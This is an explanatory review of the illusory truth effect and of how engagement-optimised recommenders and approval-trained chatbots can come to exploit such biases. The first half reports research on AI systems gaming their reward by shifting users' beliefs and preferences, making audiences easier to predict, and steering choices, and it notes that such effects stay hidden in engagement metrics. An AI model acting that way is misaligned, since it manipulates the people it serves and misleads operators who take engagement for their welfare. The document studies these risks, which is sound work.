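# The illusory truth effect and other human biases in systems optimised for engagement

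## How a system that learns from behaviour can come to exploit a bias

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer after having met it before, whether or not it is true. It is a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from sound or rational judgement. Unlike ordinary mistakes, errors caused by a bias repeatedly go in the same direction, so an observer can predict them. The mere-exposure effect is a related tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it.

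Much of what people read, watch and buy now reaches them through software that learns from their responses. A recommender system chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the songs on a streaming service. Chatbots also learn from responses when developers train them on users' approval. Because of how it learns, such software can come to exploit a bias even though nobody designed it to.

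### Belief, preference and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, a preference is what the person wants or values, and behaviour is what the person does. For example, a man who buys his lunch at the same bakery every working day believes that all the bread is made on the premises, and he prefers rye to white. On Tuesday he is late and takes a white roll because the white rolls are next to the till. If a neighbour tells him that the bread arrives by van, his belief changes but he still prefers rye. If the baker moves the rye to the till, he buys rye the next time he is late, although his beliefs and preferences are the same as before. If he comes to like white rolls better after a year of hurried lunches, his preference has changed, which is called a preference shift. The bakery's sales records include only what he buys, and not what he believes or prefers.

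A recommender learns from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) write in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that companies choose these behaviours because they believe them to be correlated with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is imperfect, and Lerman (2026) warns in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that anyone who treats behaviour, preference and value as interchangeable risks confusing engagement with welfare.

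The reward is the number that a learning system is trained to increase. For a recommender it is usually some mixture of engagement signals, and for a chatbot it may be a thumbs-up.

### The training loop

Commercial recommenders differ in detail, but Stray and colleagues describe a common design. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, typically by predicting how likely the user is to respond in various ways and taking a weighted sum of the predictions. With invented weights of 10 for a share and 1 for a like, a post with a 5% chance of being shared and a 20% chance of being liked scores 0.05 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.7. Other signals, such as the credibility of the source, may raise or lower the total. The user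 sees the top-scoring items, often after a final adjustment for variety.

Learning turns this into a loop:

1. The system shows the items with the highest scores.
2. It records how the user responds.
3. It updates its predictions so that they fit the new records better.
4. It scores the items again with the updated predictions, and shows the new top of the list.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle as collection, learning and serving, and notes that serving affects what users do later. From the start, the records therefore cover responses to the items the system showed and contain little or nothing about the rest.

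### Why a regularity is enough

A system can learn to exploit a bias without having a concept of bias. Suppose that people click slightly more often on headlines they have seen before. The update in step 3 will then give more weight to whatever feature of the data correlates with earlier exposure, and familiar headlines will move up the list. The software doesn't record why people clicked, so it would store the same weight if they clicked because those headlines were better written. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) says that mainstream recommenders "do not truly understand people" and naively optimise measures such as the click rate.

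Lerman argues that biases are especially likely to surface this way because quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system that gains from accurate prediction will therefore tend to rely on them. The argument draws on several research literatures, and Lerman does not test it with a new experiment.

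In an experiment on a simpler task, a system learned to steer people's choices after training only on records of other people's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, each choice producing a smiley or a sad face. They trained a neural network on the records of 484 people until it could predict the next choice. They then trained a second system by trial and error against that network, rewarding it whenever the simulated person picked a target square. The second system had to place exactly 25 smiley faces behind each square, so it could not simply put more behind the target. When 157 new participants played against it, they chose the target on 70% of trials.

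The system reached this figure by tending to place the target square's smiley faces on trials when the person was likely to pick the target, and to use up the other square's smiley faces when the person was unlikely to see them. The researchers had not programmed that tactic, but they had set steering people's choices as the goal, which the operator of a feed ordinarily does not do. The game also affected only small choices. The result is good evidence that a machine can learn to use regularities in human choice without any theory of them, but it does not show how often a system with an ordinary commercial reward does so.

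### An invented example: two claims

In this example with invented numbers, a system sends the same 10,000 people one claim a day, either A or B. Each claim draws a reaction, such as a click, from 10% of people who have never seen it. Each earlier showing of a claim raises its reaction rate by one percentage point, up to a maximum of five points. The claims are otherwise alike.

The system shows the claim with the higher measured rate, and if the rates are tied, it keeps showing the current claim. Both claims had a rate of 10% in a trial on other people, so on the first day the system picks one at random, which happens to be A.

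| Day | Reactions to A that day | A's measured rate so far | B's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 11.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 30 | 15% | 14.5% | 10% |

Claim A is ahead after the second day and stays ahead permanently. If the coin had landed the other way, B would have had A's figures instead. Both claims would have risen to 15% if the system had alternated them. A leads only because of the order in which the system showed the claims, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether either one is true.

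The measurements are nevertheless accurate. On day 30, A does draw more reactions than B would, and switching to B would mean 500 fewer reactions on the first day. More data of the same kind would only confirm the choice. The figures also don't show how repetition affected these people. They may believe A more than they did, like it more, or merely recognise it and click.

A lead can also arise without any change in the user. Suppose there is no bonus for repetition and the trial covers only 100 people, of whom 11 react to A and 9 to B by chance. The system then shows A every day, gathers no more data on B and may never detect that the two are equal. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes these cases because skewed training data can produce a loop even when preferences do not change.

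Real feeds are more complicated, because their operators can show some items at random to learn about them, and people grow tired of what they see too often. Not every model with feedback produces a runaway loop, either. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) studies a single user whose interests shift slightly with each recommendation, and reports that certain kinds of random variation in those interests prevent the loop from forming.

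Early luck does, however, decide outcomes among real people. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, participants rated songs by unknown artists in lists ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, different songs did well in otherwise identical settings, and quality, as measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of popularity. The leading songs gained their advantage from visible popularity and a high place in the list, not from repetition.

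### Three routes from a bias to a higher reward

A system can raise its reward without changing its users, by choosing content that triggers a bias they already have. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) models a social network in which users are more likely to share messages that agree with their opinions (confirmation bias) or are negative in tone (negativity bias). A recommender that maximises engagement in such a network would probably show more and more of both kinds of message as it learns each user's habits. Using a bias is not always harmful, and *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (2024) argues that recommenders can serve people better by taking some biases into account.

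A system can also change users so that it gets later responses more easily. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. They count the second as a form of cheating, though the scoring rule doesn't forbid it. One of their examples is the illusory truth effect. Experiments support the claim that exposure to a fake news story makes people judge it more accurate, but Krueger and colleagues only presume that this makes people more interested in such content later.

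The remaining way a system can come to exploit a bias is by treating a biased response as evidence of what the user wants. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) models this for people's habit of favouring their own social group. In the model, the chance of a click rises with *u* × (1 − *b* × *g*), where *u* is the item's value to the user, *g* is 1 if the item comes from a member of another group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the strength of the bias, which is greater when people choose fast. A system that ranks by clicks never observes *u*, so it ranks items from the other group lower than their value warrants, and the error is larger when the people it learned from chose faster.

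In one experiment, 981 people picked from films recommended by strangers, whose names were assigned at random to signal race and gender. Participants with ample time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender was from their own group. Under time pressure, the difference was 3.1 points. A simple model trained on the choices made with ample time ranked own-group recommendations about 1 place higher than the others, while a model trained on the rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

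A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits less well. The raw choices showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, yet the trained models still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 in the other condition. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging over many choices removes noise, and that ranking turns small differences in click rates into whole places. This explains how the rankings could show a gap when the raw choices showed no significant one, but it explains less well why the gap was larger after rushed choices, where favouritism in the raw data was, if anything, slightly smaller.

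They also examined Facebook, where 662 users in the United States shared their screens and rated posts from their News Feed by how much they wanted to see them (their stated preferences). Among posts that users rated equally, the feed ranked those from friends of another race lower. Facebook's ranking of suggested new friends showed no detectable gap, and users report taking more care when choosing friends than when browsing posts. The same pattern appeared in India between Hindus and Muslims. The comparison suggests that haste causes the gap but doesn't isolate its effect, because the two Facebook systems also differ in other ways.

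The routes can operate at the same time. In the example of the two claims, each showing of A changes the audience, and an operator who concludes from the 15% that people want A also misreads the audience.

### Short and long horizons

Which of these routes training will favour depends on how far ahead the reward reaches. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) gives the standard formula for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The system maximises *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ and so on, where *R*₀ is the immediate reward, *R*₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A myopic recommender has γ at 0 and is trained to maximise only the user's next response, while a long-horizon recommender has γ close to 1 and is trained to maximise the total of responses over many steps.

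Suppose a new claim C arrives once A has reached 15%. C draws 12% at first and gains from repetition as A did, up to 17%. A myopic recommender never shows C, because 12 is less than 15. A long-horizon recommender can show it, getting fewer reactions than A would bring for three days, the same number on the fourth, and a higher total from the eighth day on. It takes the early loss to make people more responsive through repetition, so changing the audience is now part of the strategy. The calculation is the same whether C is true or false. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, find a similar incentive where some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

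A short horizon removes the incentive to invest in such changes, but they can still happen. The system that showed A every day was myopic, and it made its audience as responsive to A as repetition could make them. Krueger and colleagues add that a myopic design is harder to achieve than it looks. If developers run several myopic versions side by side and repeatedly copy the best performers, the selection can favour versions that changed their users, even though no single version had an incentive to do so. Engagement counts would not reveal the problem in either case. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender could overwrite a user's preferences entirely and still perform well by the usual measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

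## What repeated statements do to belief in the laboratory

In the example of the two claims, repetition raised the rate at which people reacted. Psychologists have spent almost fifty years measuring its narrower effect on ratings of truth. Their experiments usually don't involve a recommender or clicks, so they don't show whether stronger belief also leads to more engagement.

### The standard experiment

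A typical experiment has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a list of statements, often while doing another task such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, immediately or up to several months later, they rate how true they find a second set of statements, which mixes statements from the first list with new ones in random order. Researchers measure the illusory truth effect by subtracting the average truth rating of the new statements from that of the repeated ones.

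The experiment works best with statements that few people can check from memory. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, first tested 240 trivia statements on 77 British people. They kept the 64 true and 64 false statements whose average ratings were closest to the middle of a seven-point scale. One of the false ones was "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". They also rotated the lists, so that a statement repeated for one participant was new for another. Differences between the statements therefore cannot explain why the repeated ones score higher.

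Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions, two weeks apart, their participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session, while others appeared only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the others. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give a true example, that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials.

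The 1977 design lets researchers compare a statement's ratings at the first and second encounters, or compare repeated statements with new ones in the same session. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the 51 studies published up to 2006. They found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations with the first comparison and about 0.5 with the second. Most researchers since then have used the second.

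Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, point to earlier work in which the illusory truth effect occurred reliably only when participants saw repeated and new statements together. The effect is usually explained by processing fluency, the felt ease with which people read, understand or recall information, and repeated statements may feel easy only next to harder ones. Social media feeds normally mix familiar and unfamiliar items, so this is less of an obstacle to applying the results there than it may seem.

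### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most comprehensive estimate. It combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. The average effect, measured as Hedges' *g* (the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples), was 0.37. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 0.30 to 0.44.

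This figure already includes a large correction, without which the average would be 0.57, as Ye, Attali and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Information* (2026). The smaller and less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished. An earlier review had found that a suspiciously high share of studies of the illusory truth effect, 96%, reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a line relating each effect to its imprecision and took the value it predicts for a perfectly precise study. They caution that this method is less accurate when results vary a lot between studies, as they do here.

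Many of the original articles also left out numbers needed for the calculation. Ye and colleagues filled in 136 missing standard deviations and 282 missing correlations, and the corrected average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they chose. On a standard checklist for bias, 139 of the 182 studies raised some concerns, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The effects in those studies did not differ significantly from those in the rest. The effect is therefore well established, but its exact average size is less certain.

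If ratings of old and new statements are normally distributed with equal spread, *g* = 0.37 means that a randomly chosen old statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time. The figure would be 50% if there were no effect, and 66% with the uncorrected average of 0.57. If a study calculated the spread from each participant's average rating, the 60% applies to those averages. Single ratings vary more, so the figure for two single statements would be closer to 50%.

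Ye and colleagues' estimates imply that the underlying effect varies widely across experimental conditions, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the variation follows a normal curve, about one condition in five has an effect below zero. The features they coded, such as the type of statement and the participants' task, account for about 37% of the variation between studies.

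Lesche and Stump built a public database of 808,231 trials from 12,249 participants and found that the size of the effect varied substantially from person to person, and that the amount of variation depended on the delay. Almost all the research in the meta-analysis comes from Europe and North America, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether people elsewhere respond the same way.

The table gives the averages that Ye and colleagues found for different materials and settings.

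| Materials or setting | *g* | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Statements nobody can verify | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 | 12 |
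| Repetition in the same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repetition in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Each person rates old and new statements | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 361 |
| Separate groups rate old and new statements | 0.17 | −0.28 to 0.61 | 5 |
| First exposure of 5 seconds or less | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 77 |
| First exposure of more than 5 seconds | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 92 |
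| First exposure at the participant's own pace | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 179 |
| Written statements | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 257 |
| Spoken statements | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 62 |
| Online experiments | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 196 |
| Face-to-face experiments | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.43 | 169 |

These simple averages don't account for other differences between the experiments. Studies with headlines, for instance, may also have used different tasks or delays from studies with trivia. In a second analysis, Ye and colleagues held the other coded features constant and still found a smaller effect for headlines than for plain statements. The effect was larger after exposures of more than five seconds, but that result weakened when they filled in the missing numbers differently. None of the other contrasts in the table was statistically significant in this second analysis, and neither the rating scale nor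 the time participants had for their ratings made a significant difference.

Two of the non-significant contrasts matter for systems that choose what people see. Repetition raised ratings of false statements about as much as ratings of true ones, so a system that repeats whatever draws reactions would make both more believable. The effect was also at least as large when a claim was repeated in different words (gist repetition) as when it was repeated verbatim, although only 16 effect sizes support this. A claim may therefore gain credibility from repetition even if every post words it differently.

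### How much each further showing adds

Ye and colleagues excluded experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, so their average describes the effect of a single earlier exposure. A popular claim can appear in a feed many more times. Hassan and Barber, who found only four earlier studies with more than three repetitions, ran two experiments to test the effect of frequent repetition.

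In the first experiment, 51 Americans saw 50 trivia statements in random order, each one, three, five, seven or nine times, and rated how interesting they found each statement at that moment. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment had 57 participants and showed statements up to 27 times. The table gives the average truth ratings.

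| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The largest gain comes at the second encounter, when people rate a statement they have seen once before. That earlier showing added 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second, about half of the total gain in each. The next eight showings together added 0.42 and 0.52 points. Another 18 added 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant.

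Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic. If *n* is the number of earlier showings, ratings rise in proportion to log(1 + *n*), so each doubling of 1 + *n* adds the same amount. They correlated each participant's ratings with this curve and with a straight line. The average correlation was 0.52 for the curve and 0.46 for the line in the first experiment, and 0.56 and 0.47 in the second.

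The logarithmic curve fits the ratings better than the straight line, but not especially well. A curve running from 3.64 at no showings to 4.87 at 27 would give the first showing a gain of about 0.26 points, less than half of what Hassan and Barber measured. The measured ratings rose faster at first and were nearly flat after nine showings. Hassan and Barber reason that because a logarithm has no upper limit, belief could in theory keep rising for ever, though by amounts too small to matter. Their data are equally consistent with a ceiling, but they did not test a curve that has one.

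In the example of the two claims, each showing added the same amount until the fifth. These experiments did not test whether reactions follow belief. If they do, then under the measured pattern a claim would get ahead sooner and gain less from further showings.

The experiments were small, and each lost over 40% of the people who had completed the first session. The exposure sessions took about an hour, and boredom may have increased the effect, because people who process statements superficially seem more prone to it. Hassan and Barber used only true statements because they did not want participants to leave with false beliefs.

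Repetition can also backfire when people notice a purpose behind it. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system repeated the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty between one and seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt at persuasion, which lowered their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. Belief could also decline for other reasons after many more repetitions. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis of the mere-exposure effect, which found that liking increases up to about 62 exposures and then falls. An experiment that stopped at 27 could not have detected a similar turning point for belief.

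### How long the effect lasts

Dechêne and colleagues found no relationship between the delay and the size of the effect. The average effect, comparing old statements with new ones, was 0.48 for tests on the same day, 0.43 for tests within a week and 0.48 for longer delays. This was puzzling because the common explanations rely on memory, which fades over time.

Nearly all of those comparisons were between studies that differed in much besides the delay. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people after different delays. Participants first sorted 64 statements into topics such as geography or sport, without judging whether they were true. They then rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones immediately, and did the same with different sets of statements after a day, a week and a month. The analysis covered 567 people, 507 of whom took part in the last session, and the researchers had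 registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

On the seven-point scale, participants rated repeated statements higher than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the decline came from the repeated ones. The difference after a month was about a fifth of the original but still statistically significant. The share of participants who rated the repeated statements higher on average fell from 75% to 61%, compared with the nearly 50% expected by chance if repetition had no effect.

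The 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues leaves it unclear how delay changes the effect. The average effect was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 for tests later the same day, 0.36 for delays of up to a week and 0.25 for longer ones. This apparent decline was not significant after adjustment for other features, and the only significant difference was that the effect was smaller on the same day than later in the same week. Ye and colleagues suspect that delay interacts with the task at first exposure, but their method could not detect such an interaction. Individual experiments also conflict. Henderson and colleagues mention one that found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, and another in which the effect shrank over the same period.

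Henderson and colleagues' result deserves more weight than the pooled averages for trivia that people read without judging, because only the delay changed in their study. They did not study topics on which people hold strong views, so the result may not apply to those.

A feed can show a claim again before the effect of the last showing has worn off. Neither of the two recent experiments tested this. Henderson and colleagues showed each statement only once before testing it, and Hassan and Barber showed all the repetitions in one session. The 1977 experiment comes closer, because its sessions were two weeks apart and ratings of repeated statements still rose from one session to the next. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results from their laboratory suggesting that spaced showings have a larger effect than showings in quick succession.

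### What weakens the effect

Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Ye and colleagues review research in which paying participants for accurate answers did not remove the effect. The evidence on absurd claims is mixed. Hassan and Barber report that repetition increases belief even in the claim that the earth is a perfect square, while Ye and colleagues note that it has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements.

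What happens at the first encounter makes more difference. The next table gives the averages from Ye and colleagues, again not adjusted for other features of the experiments.

| What participants did or learned | *g* | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
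| General warning before exposure | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No warning before exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| General warning before the test | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.48 | 66 |
| No warning before the test | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 41 |
| No cue about the statement's truth | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

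People who judged the truth of each statement when they first encountered it later showed little or no illusory truth effect. The difference between them and people who first did an unrelated task was still 0.32 when Ye and colleagues held other features constant. One explanation is that judging truth prompts people to draw on what they know, so they rely less on how easy a statement feels to process. Another is that they remember their first answer and repeat it, although Ye and colleagues report that the pattern persists after controlling for memory of the statements.

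Ye and colleagues report that the protection appears mainly when the test follows soon after exposure and disappears after about two days. This would explain why Hasher and colleagues found the illusory truth effect even though their participants judged the truth of every statement in every session, since the sessions were two weeks apart. People scrolling through a feed rarely stop to assess each claim, so in this respect they resemble the participants who only read or listened.

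Information that a particular statement is false had the strongest influence. On average it reversed the effect, so that people rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. The average of −0.18 combines very different cues, however, and the supplementary material gives a figure for each:

| Cue that a statement was false | *g* | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after the exposure phase | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |
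| Correction straight after the participant's answer | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
| A source that participants know to be unreliable | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| A simple label, such as "false" | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |

(The main article prints lower numbers for most of these cues, such as −1.12 for later corrections, because it gives the difference from statements without any cue.)

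Simple labels showed no reliable benefit, but five effect sizes are too few to show whether they work. The interval for labels includes both zero, which would mean that they remove the effect, and 0.43, the average without any cue. Wording may matter, since Ye and colleagues cite research in which a note that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little influence, while an explicit "false" eliminated the effect. Corrections look much more promising, but those averages are based on only nine effect sizes in total. A cue can help only if people still remember it when they judge the statement, which may partly explain why results for unreliable sources have been inconsistent.

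General warnings, which tell participants that some statements are false without saying which, made no significant difference whether they came before the exposure phase or the test phase. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Ye and colleagues often could not tell from the article whether participants had been warned. This was true of 162 of the 366 effect sizes for warnings before exposure, and 259 for warnings before the test. They also discuss an experiment in which a warning did reduce the effect, provided it came before people first read the statements.

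Udry and Barber's (2024) review of the research, *The illusory truth effect*, lists telling people about the effect and instructing them to focus on accuracy among the methods that reduce it. Ye and colleagues excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, so the pooled averages provide little evidence about such methods.

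## Why repetition raises belief, and when that is reasonable

*Truth by Repetition* reviews psychologists' explanations of the illusory truth effect and sorts them by whether they rely on how often people have encountered a statement, whether they recognise it, how familiar it feels, or how well it connects with other things in memory. All of the explanations predict that people will rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one, so the standard experiment can't distinguish between them. More useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

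### Ease as a sign of truth

According to the fluency account, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that the statement is true. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) explain that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. Coherence, clear print and earlier exposure can all make a claim feel easy to process, and so make it seem truer.

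In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth, because easy statements usually turn out to be true. If so, different experience should teach them a different rule. In a training phase, he had participants judge statements where the easy ones were false and the difficult ones true. Afterwards they rated easy statements as less true. In another experiment, only colour contrast made statements easy or difficult during training, with false ones in clear print and true ones in faint print. Participants then gave lower truth ratings to statements they had seen before, although the training had not linked repetition to falsehood.

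Later experiments limit this result. People found it harder to learn the reversed rule when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. When statements varied in both repetition and contrast, a reversal learned from contrast did not carry over to repetition. Repetition may therefore do more than make a statement easier to read.

The reversal shows that processing a statement easily and interpreting that ease are separate steps. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, estimated both from people's answers and concluded that repetition increases ease automatically, but that the interpretation of ease is not automatic. The effect of repetition also depends on the question people are asked. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of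 information*, found that repetition made people more likely to think a statement was used as fake news on social media. When the question did not mention a context, repetition made statements seem less false, as usual.

### What faces and response times add

Processing fluency is a feeling, so researchers look for signs of it that don't depend on truth ratings. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) attached electrodes to the faces of 75 students. The students sorted statements by topic, then judged some of them after ten minutes and others after a week, mixed with new statements. They answered faster for repeated statements, and the muscles that furrow and raise the eyebrows were more relaxed. Such relaxation accompanies pleasant feelings, lower mental effort and familiarity.

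These signs and the illusory truth effect both weakened over the week. The published estimates imply that the gain in speed after a week was about a third of the gain after ten minutes, and that the difference in frowning had disappeared. This fits the fluency account, but it doesn't show that relaxed muscles or pleasant feelings cause belief.

Other evidence about feelings is conflicting. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) found that participants gave higher truth ratings to statements that elicited positive feelings, but that positivity did not influence the effect of repetition. In earlier work that Stump and colleagues describe, brief negative images or words reduced the illusory truth effect after a week but not after ten minutes. Giving participants an irrelevant explanation for their feelings also reduced the effect.

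Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used response times to study how people decide whether a statement is true. Their model treats a judgement as a running total of evidence that moves towards one of two limits, "true" or "false". It uses the speed and pattern of answers to estimate where the total starts, how fast it moves and how long other steps take, such as reading and pressing a key. In the first experiment, repetition shortened those other steps, moved the starting point towards "true" and made evidence accumulate faster. All three changes were smaller after a week.

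The second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading a question from judging a one-word answer to it. Participants read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true", but they no longer accumulated evidence faster while judging the answer. Evidence accumulated faster only when the researchers included the reading time, which suggests that people begin to decide while they read. Repetition therefore seems to act at more than one stage, partly by making people lean towards "true".

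### Links between concepts in memory

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed a different cause. In this account, a statement activates concepts in memory, and people judge its truth by how many of these concepts it connects with and whether the connections agree. Repetition strengthens the connections, so the statement fits better with what is already in memory. This may also make the statement easier to process, but that ease isn't the whole explanation.

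Contradictory statements show how the referential account differs from one based on ease of reading alone. Suppose someone reads that the capybara is the largest rodent and later judges the claim that it is the smallest. The words are nearly the same, so the second statement should be easier to read than one about an unfamiliar animal. If ease of reading were enough to raise belief, the second statement should gain credibility. On the referential account it should gain none, because the earlier statement linked the same concepts in an incompatible way. Ye and colleagues also conclude from the theory that shared terms produce the effect only when the meaning is consistent.

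Unkelbach and Rom tested the account in five experiments. Both the number of connections and their coherence influenced how true people judged a statement to be. New statements also seemed truer when they shared connections with statements people had already seen. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extends this to conclusions that readers have to draw themselves. For example, someone who has read that river A is longer than river B, and that B is longer than river C, may find it easier to believe that A is longer than C.

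These results count against the idea that people respond only to the look or sound of familiar words, but they are less decisive against a fluency account based on meaning. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing or hearing a statement, from conceptual fluency, the ease of processing its meaning. Conceptual fluency and the referential account made identical predictions for the paper's experiments.

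Exposure may also change belief directly. *Illusory implications* discusses the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe any idea they consider, and only afterwards reject it if they have reason to. On that view, a higher truth rating reflects a belief that the person never rejected.

### Whether knowledge comes before fluency

Early researchers assumed that repetition raises belief only when people don't know whether a statement is true. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. The study compared two models of how people answer. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on how easy the statement is to process only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, people can rely on that ease before knowledge has any influence. The data favoured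 the fluency-first model.

The models can be written with three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* is the chance that ease leads to the answer "true", and *G* is the chance of guessing "true". For a false statement, the chance that the person calls it true is:

- knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]
- fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

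Suppose *K* is 0.95, *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of "true" answers to false statements then rises from 2.8% to 3.0% in the knowledge-first model, and from 12.3% to 22% in the fluency-first model. The best test therefore uses statements that nearly everyone knows to be false. Well-known true statements are much less informative, because people accept almost all of them even without repetition.

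*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, December 2025) challenged the 2015 conclusion. Shechter and Klauer noticed that different values of *F* and *G* gave identical predictions in the original knowledge-first model, so the data could not determine either value. The model also assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally well for true and false statements. Shechter and Klauer argued that a true statement is a better reminder because it matches the stored fact, while a false one requires the reader to recall the fact and notice the conflict. After they corrected both problems, neither model clearly outperformed the other on seven older data sets, including those from 2015.

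They then ran two new experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well, but the fluency-first model did not, even when the researchers allowed implausible statements to be less fluent and to gain less fluency from repetition.

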